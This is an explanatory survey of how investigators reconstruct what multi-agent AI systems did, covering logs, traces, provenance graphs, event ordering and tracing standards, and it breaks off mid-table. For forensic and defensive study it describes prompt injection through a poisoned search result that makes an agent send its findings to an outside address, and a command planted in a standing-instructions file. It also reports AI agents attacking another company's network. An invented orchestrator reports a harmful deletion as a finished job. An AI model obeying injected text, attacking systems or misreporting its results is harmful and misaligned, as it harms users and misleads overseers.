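# Reconstructing what multi-agent AI systems did: branching decisions, scattered logs and orchestrators

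## Agents, orchestrators and the questions an investigator asks

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that divide a task among themselves and act on other computer systems to complete it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems in finance, software supply chains and security operations. Sometimes a system does harm, and an investigator must work out what it did. The system may have deleted records, paid the wrong party or broken into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

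Reconstructing what a multi-agent system did is a task for digital forensics, the discipline of recovering and interpreting evidence from computers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes forensics from observability, which continuously monitors a running system, and from auditing, which examines a system before deployment. Forensics begins after an incident, and its findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute.

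### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this loop. A surrounding program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for something outside the model, such as a search, a command or a payment. The model only writes the request; the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

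In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. On the first turn, the model asks the program to run the tests, and the program returns three failures. On the second, the model asks to read two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces one output. A fact about the task that never enters the context cannot influence what the agent does, so investigators care about what the context held. When the context nears its size limit during a run, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may leave out instructions from early in the conversation. The software also labels how each run ended. The label "success" means that the run finished normally rather than hitting an error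 or running out of turns or money, even if the work was wrong.

### Sub-agents and orchestrators

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Anthropic's toolkit, the parent agent does this with a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent passes the sub-agent one string of text. The sub-agent also receives its own system prompt, its tools and usually a file of project-wide instructions, but it doesn't see the parent's conversation or the results of the parent's tool calls. (A variant called a fork does copy the conversation.) Anthropic therefore advises developers to put every file path, error message or decision the sub-agent needs into that string. When the sub-agent finishes, the parent receives only its final message. The model chooses when to start sub-agents and how many. By default, sub-agents can start their own, to a depth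 of three layers, with up to 20 running at once.

An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system whose orchestrator, called the lead agent, analyses a question, writes instructions for several sub-agents that search in parallel, and compiles an answer from what they return. In early versions the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The problem was the wording of the assignment, and nothing in the account suggests that the searches themselves were badly done. Somebody reading only one sub-agent's record would have had difficulty seeing the problem. When users complained that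 the agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell why until they added tracing across the whole system.

### Four kinds of record

The simplest kind of record is a log, a list of events written by one component. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does. Its *Observability primer* explains that a log entry has a time and a message, but need not belong to any particular request and usually lacks context such as where the call came from.

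A transcript is the stored sequence of one agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the transcripts of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They copied a test machine's disk before and after each action, compared the copies, and judged the transcripts to be the richest single source of evidence. Each tool call appears as a request, with its arguments and an identifier, and a result, with the same identifier and an error flag. A sub-agent's transcript is a separate file in which the parent agent's instruction has the role "user", so an investigator who opens only that file could mistake a machine's instruction for a person's.

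A trace uses shared identifiers to join events from several components into a record of one run. OpenTelemetry builds a trace from spans, each of which records the name, timing and other details of one unit of work. A root span covers the whole request, and the other spans nest beneath it. For example, when somebody loads a web page, the gateway, the service behind it and the database each contribute a span. The nested spans show the order of calls and where the time went, but not which sentence in one agent's report shaped another agent's action.

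A provenance graph links agents, messages and data items to show which influenced which. In the version proposed by Sardianos and colleagues, the nodes include people and organisations, agents, pieces of context, tool calls and messages, and each link has a type, such as "delegated", "read" or "wrote". Some links follow directly from recorded events. Links of influence are harder to establish, because every word in a shared context could be a cause of every later action. The proposed method narrows the candidates by measuring overlap between texts, then tests the rest by removing a piece of context and rerunning the system. A provenance graph is therefore partly inferred, and an investigator who relies on one should know which links were tested.

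### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to clear out inactive customer accounts. The orchestrator starts a search agent, which queries the customer database and returns a list of 4,000 accounts. It then starts a policy agent, which compares the list with the company's rules and reports that 300 of the accounts are under legal hold, which means the company must preserve them because of a lawsuit. The orchestrator then sends a deletion agent the instruction "Delete the inactive accounts on the attached list" and attaches the list of 4,000, without mentioning the hold. The deletion agent deletes all 4,000 accounts, and the orchestrator tells the employee who made the request that the job is done.

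| Component | Entries in its own log | Why the log looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent | One query, 4,000 accounts returned, no error | Every account on the list was inactive |
| Policy agent | 4,000 accounts compared, 300 holds found, report sent | It found the holds and reported them |
| Orchestrator | Three sub-agents started, three final messages received, "success" | Every sub-agent finished normally |
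| Deletion agent | One instruction received, 4,000 deletions, no error | It deleted exactly what the instruction covered |
| Database | 4,000 deletions from an account with permission to delete | The permission was valid |

The orchestrator left information from the policy agent's report out of its instruction to the deletion agent. Logs record events, not omissions, so no entry marks the mistake. An investigator could find it by comparing the report with the instruction, which requires the full text of both and some way of knowing that they belong to the same run. The deletion agent could not have caught the mistake unless it had its own access to the rules, because under the arrangement that Anthropic documents, it would never have seen the policy agent's report.

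### What happened, what caused it, and who is answerable

Sardianos and colleagues argue that current practice runs together three questions about such a case, and that each needs evidence of its own.

Reconstruction establishes what happened, and in what order, from the surviving records. Order is harder to settle when agents work in parallel. For the deleted accounts, reconstruction would give the times of the deletions, the overlap with the hold list, the text of the instruction, and the fact that the policy report arrived before the instruction went out. Gruber and Hilgert describe the product of this stage as a record of what the agent did and when, "without yet attempting to explain why". The evidence must have integrity, meaning that no stored record was changed, and completeness, meaning that no event is missing. Completeness is especially important for claims that something did not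 happen. The transcripts support the claim that the orchestrator never told the deletion agent about the hold only if they contain every message that passed between the two.

Saying that the instruction caused the loss because it omitted the hold implies that the 300 accounts would have survived if the instruction had mentioned it. The record of the actual run can't show that by itself. An investigator can test it by replay, which means running a recorded system again, either unchanged or with one event altered. Because a model can give different outputs for the same input, the investigator has to repeat the run and count how often the accounts survive. There may still be several answers, since the loss would also have been avoided if the policy agent had returned a list of the 3,700 accounts that were safe to delete, or if the database had refused to delete an account under hold. Researchers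 in failure attribution, the study of which agent and step were responsible for a failed run, have to choose among such candidates, and their choice depends on how they define a decisive step.

An investigator deciding which people or organisations are answerable will find much of the evidence outside the run. Somebody wrote the orchestrator's standing instructions, and somebody gave the deletion agent permission to delete thousands of accounts without approval. A contract may specify which company bears the loss. Sardianos and colleagues propose tracing each agent to the party it acted for, then weighing what that party could have foreseen and controlled. They don't propose automating the verdict, citing an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. The answerable party can also be different from the one that caused the failure. If an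 outside vendor's orchestrator dropped the hold, the company that owed the court those records may still have to answer for them.

The same authors turn the separation into a scale of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story drawn from the trace | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed trace, with proof of integrity and completeness | A description of what was recorded |
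| E2 | E1 plus reruns with an event removed, with stated error margins | A claim about cause |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from separately controlled systems | A claim that names a responsible party |

They expect E1 to predominate in any realistic investigation, so most inquiries using this scale would describe what happened without finding a cause. HANSARD is a design that its authors have not built. Its scale is stricter than legal practice, since courts routinely decide causation on documents and testimony without rerunning anything. The European Union's AI Act is also less strict. By the authors' account, it requires a company reporting a serious incident to describe the causal link if it has established one or thinks one reasonably likely. The scale is still useful because it guards against the mistake of reading the deletion agent's log, finding 4,000 deletions, and blaming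 the agent or its maker.

### Forensic readiness

The tier an investigation can reach depends largely on what somebody arranged to record beforehand. Forensic readiness, an idea from computer security, means arranging before any incident for the evidence an investigation would need. *Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) gave it two objectives: to maximise an environment's ability to collect credible digital evidence, and to minimise the cost of forensics when an incident occurs.

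Tan supported the second objective with results from a contest run by the Honeynet Project, which set up computers for intruders to attack. Thirteen participants analysed copies of the disk of one compromised machine. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, but the analysis took 40 billable hours on average and in some cases more than 80. Restoring the machine would have cost extra. Tan reckoned that a single lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve an 80-hour investigation. Most of Tan's recommendations are mundane. Organisations should send logs to a separate, secured machine, because an intruder can alter those on the compromised one. They should also synchronise their clocks and decide in advance how long to keep each kind of record. "What is not logged is lost", Tan wrote, while conceding that disk space is finite and that an organisation's opponents in court can use its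 logs against it. Collie's *A Strategic Model for Forensic Readiness* quotes a later, shorter definition of forensic readiness as the capability of an organisation to use digital evidence in a forensic investigation.

Preparation matters more with agents than it did for Tan's contestants, who could work from what the intruders had left on the disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears and put the assembled context second, after the working memory of the processors that run the model. The context usually disappears with the request unless somebody logs it, and Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store it. According to Sardianos and colleagues, forensic readiness has not yet reached systems of this kind. They propose that before such a system runs, whoever deploys it should publish a sealed statement of which channels it records and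 for how long, so that a court can later tell evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing.

To be ready for an investigation, the company in the example would have had to keep the full policy report and deletion instruction, under a shared identifier, on a machine that none of the agents could write to. It would also have had to keep them long enough, possibly for months, because it might well not learn of the loss until a lawyer asked for one of the 300 accounts. Not all systems keep logs that long; OpenClaw, for example, deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours.

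## How delegation turns one task into a branching graph of decisions

An agent that works alone leaves a record that an investigator can read from top to bottom. If its 19th tool call deletes the wrong file, the text that led to the deletion is in the request, the standing instructions or the 18 earlier steps.

When an agent starts four sub-agents, one sequence of decisions becomes five, and each new sequence can split again. Suppose each agent starts four others, down to a depth of three (the default limit in Anthropic's toolkit), and every agent makes 20 tool calls, including those that start sub-agents.

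| Depth | Agents at this depth | Agents in total | Tool calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (orchestrator) | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 420 |
| 3 | 64 | 85 | 1,700 |

Limiting how many agents run at once would spread this work over more time without reducing it. Three quarters of the calls come from the bottom layer, whose agents are three delegations away from the person's request.

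So far the structure is a tree, because every agent except the orchestrator has exactly one parent. If shared identifiers connect the records, an investigator can still trace any of the 1,700 calls back to the orchestrator in at most three steps, reading the parent's instruction at each step.

### Merged results and shared files

The tree shows who assigned the work, but results also travel back up it. In the invented case of the deleted accounts, the orchestrator had read both the search agent's list and the policy agent's report when it wrote the deletion agent's instruction. Once results merge like this, a decision near the end of a run can depend on any of the calls made below it, though often only through a summary. This makes the structure a graph, in which one decision can have several sources and several routes can connect the same two decisions.

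An investigator can still rule out some routes of influence. Two sub-agents that run in parallel and report only when they finish cannot influence each other unless they share a file or some other store. If they do, one can write a note that the other reads without it going through their parent. The writer's transcript shows a write and the reader's shows a read, but neither necessarily identifies the other agent, and the parent's transcript may not show the exchange. In the example, 84 delegations connect the 85 agents. If all the agents can use one folder, any of the 3,570 possible pairs may have exchanged information.

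A mistake in stored notes can also cause a failure many steps later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date memory record at step 3 that causes a visible failure at step 18. An investigator who starts from the failure and reads back only a few steps will miss the out-of-date record.

### What came before what

When agents work in parallel, it is harder to tell what happened first. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) addresses this problem in general. It borrows from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first, and defines an order in which one event precedes another only if the first could have affected the second.

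Lamport's "happened before" relation has three rules. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. And if event a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The relation is a partial order because it doesn't order concurrent events.

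In a multi-agent system, each agent's steps form one process, and instructions and final reports are the messages. The policy agent's report therefore happened before the deletions, because a chain of messages connects it to them through the orchestrator. The report could have influenced the deletions, but this order doesn't show that it did. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accordingly don't count time order as a link in their provenance graphs, and they require separate evidence for each link.

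Suppose that three sub-agents each record 10 events and that none of the timestamps is usable. The order within each branch is known, but the branches can interleave in any way. The number of possible orderings is

30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) = 5,550,996,791,340,

or about 5.6 trillion. With two branches it would be 184,756. Even if the investigator knew that all three agents had paused for one another after their fifth event, about 573 billion orderings would remain.

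The task is usually easier than these numbers make it look, because most of the orderings differ in ways that don't matter. If one branch changes a file once and another reads it once, the investigator needs only the order of those two events. The difficulty grows with the number of events that read or change the same file or database. For those events, a record kept by the file system or database can help more than any agent's transcript.

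A system can also record the partial order as it runs. A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each agent, and comparing the lists attached to two events shows whether one happened before the other. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches a vector clock to every message between agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) uses one counter per agent to order writes to shared documents, though it notes that dependencies between documents may need fuller clocks. The method depends on every exchange carrying the counters, which a note left in an ordinary folder does not do.

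### Tracing causes through an operating system

Computer security researchers used graphs of this kind two decades ago to trace break-ins to their source. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes a tool, BackTracker, that logs the requests running programs, or processes, make to the operating system. A process must make such a request to open a file, start another process or use the network. BackTracker derives dependencies from these requests. A process that reads a file depends on the file, a file depends on any process that writes to it, and a new process depends on the one that started it.

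The investigator starts with a symptom, such as a file X known to have the wrong contents at time 10, and the tool reads the log backwards from there. In King and Chen's worked example, the events at times 8 and 7 did not affect X, so the tool skips them. At time 6, process C wrote to X, so the tool adds C to the graph and then looks for events that affected C before time 6. It adds file 1 because C read it at time 5, and process A because A started C at time 4. The tool continues this way to the start of the log, leaving out everything that could not have affected X by time 10.

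King and Chen tried it on three real attacks against machines they had left open to intruders, and on one attack they staged themselves on a heavily loaded machine. Two of the real attacks appeared in the same 24-hour log.

| Attack | Events in the log | Events in the graph | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bind | 1,204,166 | 9,825 | 28 |
| ptrace | 1,204,166 | 2,635 | 25 |
| openssl-too | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
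| Staged attack | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

The backward walk removed most of the events, but the 9,825 that remained were still too many for a person to read. Many of them involved files that nearly every process uses. The bash command shell, for example, reads a history file when it starts and commonly writes to it when it exits, so every shell depends on every earlier one. King and Chen filtered out such files, but acknowledged that a filter can also remove a link that the intruder used.

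Long-running programs cause a bigger problem called dependency explosion. Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues describe it in *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* as dependencies building up in such programs until they become hard to unravel. For example, a browser may stay open all day, reading from hundreds of websites and saving dozens of files. Because the operating system treats the browser as one process, each saved file appears to depend on everything the browser read before saving it.

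*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) shows how hard it can be to trace a file to the connection it came from. In one test case, a user opened a malicious link in an email and Firefox downloaded a hostile program. The graph from the ordinary system log contained 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. Timestamps didn't help identify it, because Firefox queues file writes and carries them out later. The connection closest in time to the write was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the page and the saving of the file.

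Their remedy was execution partitioning, which divides a long-running process into smaller units. Such programs typically run in a loop, and each pass handles one request, email or page. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs and found such loops in all of them. Their tool, BEEP, marks where each pass begins and ends. It also records when one pass uses data that another left in memory, so the graph keeps real connections between units. In the Firefox case, the graph shrank from 354 links to 23 and still led back to the right email. For 100 files picked at random from a day's use, the graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average.

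The method takes few resources to run, but somebody has to prepare each program in advance with sample runs. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) report that provenance analysis still has trouble with scale and adoption, despite a large research programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They suggest that AI agents could help by reading the provenance graphs.

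### Why a shared context makes the explosion worse

An agent also runs in a loop, but it is hard to partition in the same way because the results of earlier calls stay in the context, so the passes aren't independent. An agent that makes 20 sequential calls has 190 pairs in which an earlier call could have influenced a later one. For 85 such agents, there are 16,150 pairs, not counting anything that passed between agents.

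In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, an employee opened three secret files in one text editor, copied a passage from one of them into a web page, and later downloaded the page from home. The ordinary log pointed to all three files and 38 network connections. BEEP identified the right file and connection because copying and pasting made the editor write to a particular place in memory and then read from it. A language model has no equivalent operation for an investigator to watch. It computes each word of its output from the whole context, so a tool that tracks data through memory would connect every passage in that context to every action.

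Systems that try to stop hostile text from steering an agent run into the same difficulty. They label untrusted text and track the label through the run. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a system called Fides, the basic method gives a model's response the labels of every message in its input. The paper concedes that this may be too cautious. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adopts a similar rule on the ground that no general procedure can decide whether a passage materially influenced a later decision. False alarms may be acceptable for prevention, but a method that marks everything as affected doesn't help an investigator identify which decisions the text influenced.

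Sardianos and colleagues call this a more severe dependency explosion than the one that led to execution partitioning. They propose a similar remedy that divides the context instead of the running time. Each stretch of text that came from a distinct source at a given time becomes one unit. The investigator then has perhaps 30 passages to consider rather than 50,000 words, but still has to find out which passages mattered.

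### Influence that leaves no link for the operating system to record

The operating system could detect every exchange that BackTracker tracked. With an agent, the operating system may detect that a process received encrypted data from a model provider and then ran a command. But it can't detect that the agent ran the command because of a sentence it read on a web page ten minutes earlier.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a search result changes what an agent does without its wording appearing in the agent's output. The poisoned result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent calls a different tool from the one it would normally have used. Because the agent sends its own research, comparing the text it sent with the text it read may reveal no copying. The search result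 influenced the choice of tool, which took place inside the model.

Some of these links can be recovered. Cai and colleagues built an auditing program, NeuroTaint, that compares passages by meaning as well as wording and follows stored text from one session to the next. Where it finds no shared content, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action if neutral text had replaced the suspect passage. On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false links and has a maximum of 1, while Fides scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. The program also had full logs, including the models' reasoning text, whereas investigators will often have less complete logs.

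Shared files are the most promising case because the operating system does handle them. Bao, Liu and colleagues point out in *AgentLoupe* (2026) that ordinary system-level tracking shows a whole agent session as a single node. Their tool reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption, labels each exchange, and attaches the label to any file the agent then writes. In one test, an agent session planted a malicious command in a file of standing instructions. A later session opened the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request. The label on the file connected the two sessions, which had no process in common.

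This is evidence that shared memory need not remain an invisible link. But it rests on two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels connect the wrong things or miss a connection. They also say that the risk of dependency explosion remains. And a label can show only that the second session opened a file that the first had written. In the test, the planted command matched the executed one, so it was easy to infer that one had led to the other. If the file had contained a vague remark about priorities, the same label would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

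Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect. King and Chen noted that BackTracker can't connect a login to an earlier password theft if the intruder memorized the password, because the link between the two events is in the intruder's memory. If an agent steals a password and later logs in with it in the same session, the password is in its context, where an investigator can find it if somebody stored the context.

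### Does ordinary distributed software branch just as much?

Judged by scale alone, little of this is new. A large website may split a single request among dozens of services, which run in parallel and share databases, and a tree of 1,700 calls is not large by the standards of commercial software. Lamport's paper is about networked computers in general, and the explosion that Lee and colleagues measured came from a browser and an email program. The tools built for commercial software remain useful, and *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) treats conventional tracing as necessary but not sufficient for agents.

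Ordinary software branches according to code written in advance. An engineer can read that code, establish that the payment service never uses the customer's comments, and rule out that link. *AgentSight* (2025) argues that nobody can determine from the code what an agent will do, because a model interprets instructions in ordinary language while the system runs. Any text that reached the agent therefore remains a possible cause of its behavior until other evidence rules it out.

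Delegation also makes it harder to tell which agent did what. Wong and Chen observe that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent, and two agents may issue commands through the same program. Matching tool calls to the computer's activity by time alone can then misattribute one agent's actions to another. Their tool links a tool call to a process only if it finds exactly one that fits. In tests, it correctly made no link when it found several candidates, but it could link to the wrong process when the record of the right one was missing.

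How much an investigator has to reconstruct depends on the orchestrator's design. If the orchestrator is a conventional program that always runs the same four agents in the same order, the investigator knows the shape of the graph in advance and only has to work out what happened inside each agent's context. If the orchestrator is a model that decides during the run how many agents to start and what to tell them, the investigator also has to recover the shape of the graph from the records.

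## What the logs contain and why they do not join up

An investigator has to reconstruct the structure of a run from records in at least six places. Developers built each kind of record for its own purpose, such as debugging, billing or access control, and each kind identifies events in its own way. The table follows one database call by the deletion agent in the invented case.

| Place | What it typically records | How it identifies the event |
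|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (the program that runs the loop) | The tool call, its arguments and its result | Session and tool-call identifiers |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the model's answer | Response identifier, customer account |
| Tool server (the program that offers the tool) | The request received and the result returned | Request number, client's name |
| Identity system (which issues and checks credentials) | The granting of access to the database | Account or credential |
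| Operating system | Processes, files and connections | Process number |
| Network equipment | Times, addresses and amounts of data | Addresses and ports |

The agent framework's record is usually the fullest, but it doesn't show what happened inside a tool, only the result the tool returned. If a tool reports success after doing half the work, the transcript shows success. The model provider has a record of the model's request for a deletion, but can't tell from it whether the deletion happened, because the customer's own program carries it out. The tool server's log has the arguments, but usually nothing about the conversation that produced them. An identity system may record that an account obtained access, but not what it did next. Operating system and network records show activity without the reasons for it. Because most programs encrypt their traffic, a network capture usually shows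 which machines were in contact and when, but not what they exchanged.

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match these records by time and content. This can work well for one agent on a machine with little other activity. OpenClaw's runtime log, for example, lists the tools available to the model in each run but doesn't include the session's name. Gruber and Hilgert found that the list typically appears immediately after a run starts, so an investigator can often assign it to the right session.

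Suppose 20 agents run at once and each queries the same database every 10 seconds under the same account, so the database receives two queries a second. If its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the framework's, each call in a transcript could match about eight entries in the database log. The wording of the query may identify the right one, but agents working on parts of the same task often send similar queries.

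### How distributed tracing joins records

Distributed tracing avoids this guesswork by giving each run a trace identifier and passing it along with every request. Each component's span carries that identifier, its own identifier, and the identifier of the parent span that requested the work.

W3C's *Trace Context*, from the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines how one program passes these identifiers to another in the headers of a web request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools offered by other programs, uses the same format. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example of the field, called traceparent:

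`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, and the 16 after them identify the caller's span. The final 01 means the caller may have recorded its own part of the trace.

In the invented case, the orchestrator's program would generate a trace identifier and open a root span when the employee's request arrived. It would send the trace identifier and the span's identifier to the deletion agent along with the instruction. The deletion agent's program would open a new span with the same trace identifier and record the orchestrator's span as its parent. When it called the database tool, it would pass on the trace identifier and give its own span as the parent. Each component would send its finished spans to a central store, which would group them by trace identifier and nest each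 span under its parent.

The surrounding program handles the identifiers outside the model's context, so the model can't lose or miscopy them. But a trace with only identifiers and times would not reveal that the legal hold was missing, because that is visible only in the text of the messages.

Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough for an engineer who wants to know why requests are slow, but an investigator needs the trace of one particular run. If the company keeps one trace in ten at random, that trace is probably missing.

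### What the standards require

Joined records are easier to use if every component gives its fields the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. They also define names for details such as the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and the model that responded. The document has the status "Development", so the names can still change. It advises software that already uses an older version to keep using it by default, so one run can contain spans that use two sets of names.

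OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they were still in development. Other conventions are also in use. Kube Agentic Networking, a group within Kubernetes, a project for managing software across many machines, points to earlier ones such as OpenInference, whose fields need translating into OpenTelemetry's.

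For an investigator, the more serious gap is the missing text of the messages. OpenTelemetry makes the system instructions and the chat history sent to the model "opt-in", so software that follows the conventions leaves them out unless a developer turns them on. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of Python starts recording calls to OpenAI's models, but capturing the prompts and answers requires a separate setting. A developer who adds only that line gets the timing and size of each call, but not what the agents told one another. The default is defensible because prompts often contain personal data, but it omits the text an investigator would need most in a case like the deleted accounts.

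MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 reserves a place for the trace identifier in each request, but including the identifier is optional. The client's name is also optional, and the protocol doesn't verify it. However, every request must state the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either.

The same revision removed protocol-level sessions and the header carrying a session identifier that could have helped investigators (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Servers must now treat each request independently, and unrelated requests may share a connection, so an investigator can't assume that everything on one connection belongs to one run.

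Request numbers are a poor substitute. A number has to be unique only among the sender's unanswered requests, so it can recur later. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new number, so a server's log could contain two deletion requests for a single tool call in the agent's transcript. Some servers give the client an explicit handle for work that spans several calls, and the client passes it back as an ordinary tool argument. If the handle appears in both the transcript and the server's log, an investigator can use it to join them.

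Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for passing tasks between agents, including agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched it in April 2025 and its first stable specification appeared in March 2026. Under A2A's guidance, clients and servers "SHOULD" take part in distributed tracing and pass on the W3C headers. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason.

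A2A also lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal state, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the protocol does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. Even with the identifier intact, a trace may therefore show only that an outside agent accepted a task and answered four minutes later.

An optional A2A extension can fill in some of this. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a log in which an agent lists its steps, each a tool call or a call to another agent. The second agent's log can be nested inside the first's, but only if the second agent also supports the extension.

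### How a chain breaks

Suppose each hop from one component to the next preserves the identifier 95% of the time, and losses are independent. The chance that the identifier survives 20 hops is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per hop, the chance is about 82%.

Delegation chains are often shorter than that. In the earlier tree of 85 agents, a tool call in the bottom layer is four hops from the person's request, counting three delegations and the call itself. If the identifier survives each hop 95% of the time, about 81% of those calls stay connected to the request. Losing the identifier higher in the tree disconnects more calls. If it disappears when the orchestrator starts one of its four sub-agents, that whole branch of 21 agents and 420 tool calls is disconnected.

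The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a component that drops the identifier tends to drop it every time. In a proposed change to kagent, open-source software for running agents on Kubernetes, the developer syn-zhu (2026) reported that its controller was discarding the headers of requests it passed to agents, including traceparent. The change routes requests around the controller and sets up the agents' own software to read the identifier. A consistent fault like this is easier to find than a random one, if somebody checks a trace before an incident.

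Mismatched names can have the same effect. Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to agents, gives the example of one program storing the identifier as "traceparent" while another uses "otel.traceparent", so neither finds the identifier the other stored. Model Context Protocol set standard names in its specification to prevent such variants.

A break of this kind rarely produces an error. A component that receives no identifier normally starts a new trace with a new root span, as if a person had made a new request. The investigator then has two traces that both look complete, and searching for the first one's identifier will not find the second.

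Some tools leave no span at all. According to *Server Context*, part of the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit, the toolkit passes the trace identifier to the tool unchanged but leaves the developer to connect it to a tracing system. If the developer doesn't, the trace can still contain the agent's side of the call, but not which files or databases the tool used. If the tool calls another service without forwarding the identifier, that service's work ends up in a separate trace.

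An investigator who can't use the identifier may fall back on account names, but these don't distinguish agents that share credentials. Under MCP's specification, a tool server that communicates with its client through standard input and output, as local servers do, should take its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Agents whose tools start with the same settings will therefore act under the same account. In the invented case, the 4,000 deletions might appear in the database log under an account that the search agent and the deletion agent both used. Separate accounts would solve this, but when an orchestrator creates agents during the run, something must also issue their credentials then.

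Kube Agentic Networking proposes passing the trace identifier together with the identifier of the user who delegated authority. That could connect an action to a person even when several agents share an account. But it would be weaker evidence than a login, because the user's identifier is an unsigned label that a program handling the request can alter.

### What AutoGen left on a machine

Without tracing, an investigator depends on whatever the framework happened to leave behind. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) looks for such artifacts in an early multi-agent framework whose agents solve a task by exchanging messages.

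Walker and colleagues used a system of two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One proposed solutions, and the other stood in for the user and judged them. The pair had three tasks: write a program that counts prime numbers, draft an email selling car insurance, and show code that might crash a program. The researchers started each task from the same saved state of a Windows 10 virtual machine and recorded all network traffic. After the agents had exchanged three messages, the researchers forced the program running them to quit and saved the machine's disk and memory.

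The disk showed when somebody had installed AutoGen and held the script containing the user's first message. The network capture showed connections to OpenAI's service, but the contents were encrypted and the researchers did not try to decrypt them. Memory sometimes contained the model's responses, though what survived varied from task to task. These traces were the best evidence for connecting a particular output to the machine, but the researchers concluded that such attribution was difficult overall. They couldn't settle whether an investigator could tell an agent's prompts from a person's, partly because AutoGen kept no lasting record of the agents' conversation. Its developers had withdrawn support for its logging function as of version 0.2.

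Walker and colleagues saved the memory straight after each task, which made evidence easier to recover than it would be for an investigator who arrives days later, when a restart may have erased the memory. However, Gruber and Hilgert observe that the study did not treat reasoning text or structured records of actions as kinds of evidence to look for, so some of the gaps may be due to what it searched for.

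The result is mainly of historical interest because it concerns two agents and an old version of a fast-changing framework. AG2 is a framework descended from AutoGen, and its documentation, *Tracing Remote Agents*, now describes how to pass W3C identifiers between agents on different machines so that all their spans share one trace. According to the documentation, developers without tracing have to correlate the logs of each service by hand.

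### What OpenClaw left on a machine

Gruber and Hilgert found far more on the disk of a machine running OpenClaw. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data. They then ran version 2026.2.2-3 on a Linux virtual machine, from installation to conversations with the agent, and used a program to compare successive disk images for files that had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out the system's background activity, they checked the recovered data against what they had entered.

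They sorted the evidence into five kinds, which they call planes.

| Kind of artifact | What it can establish | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
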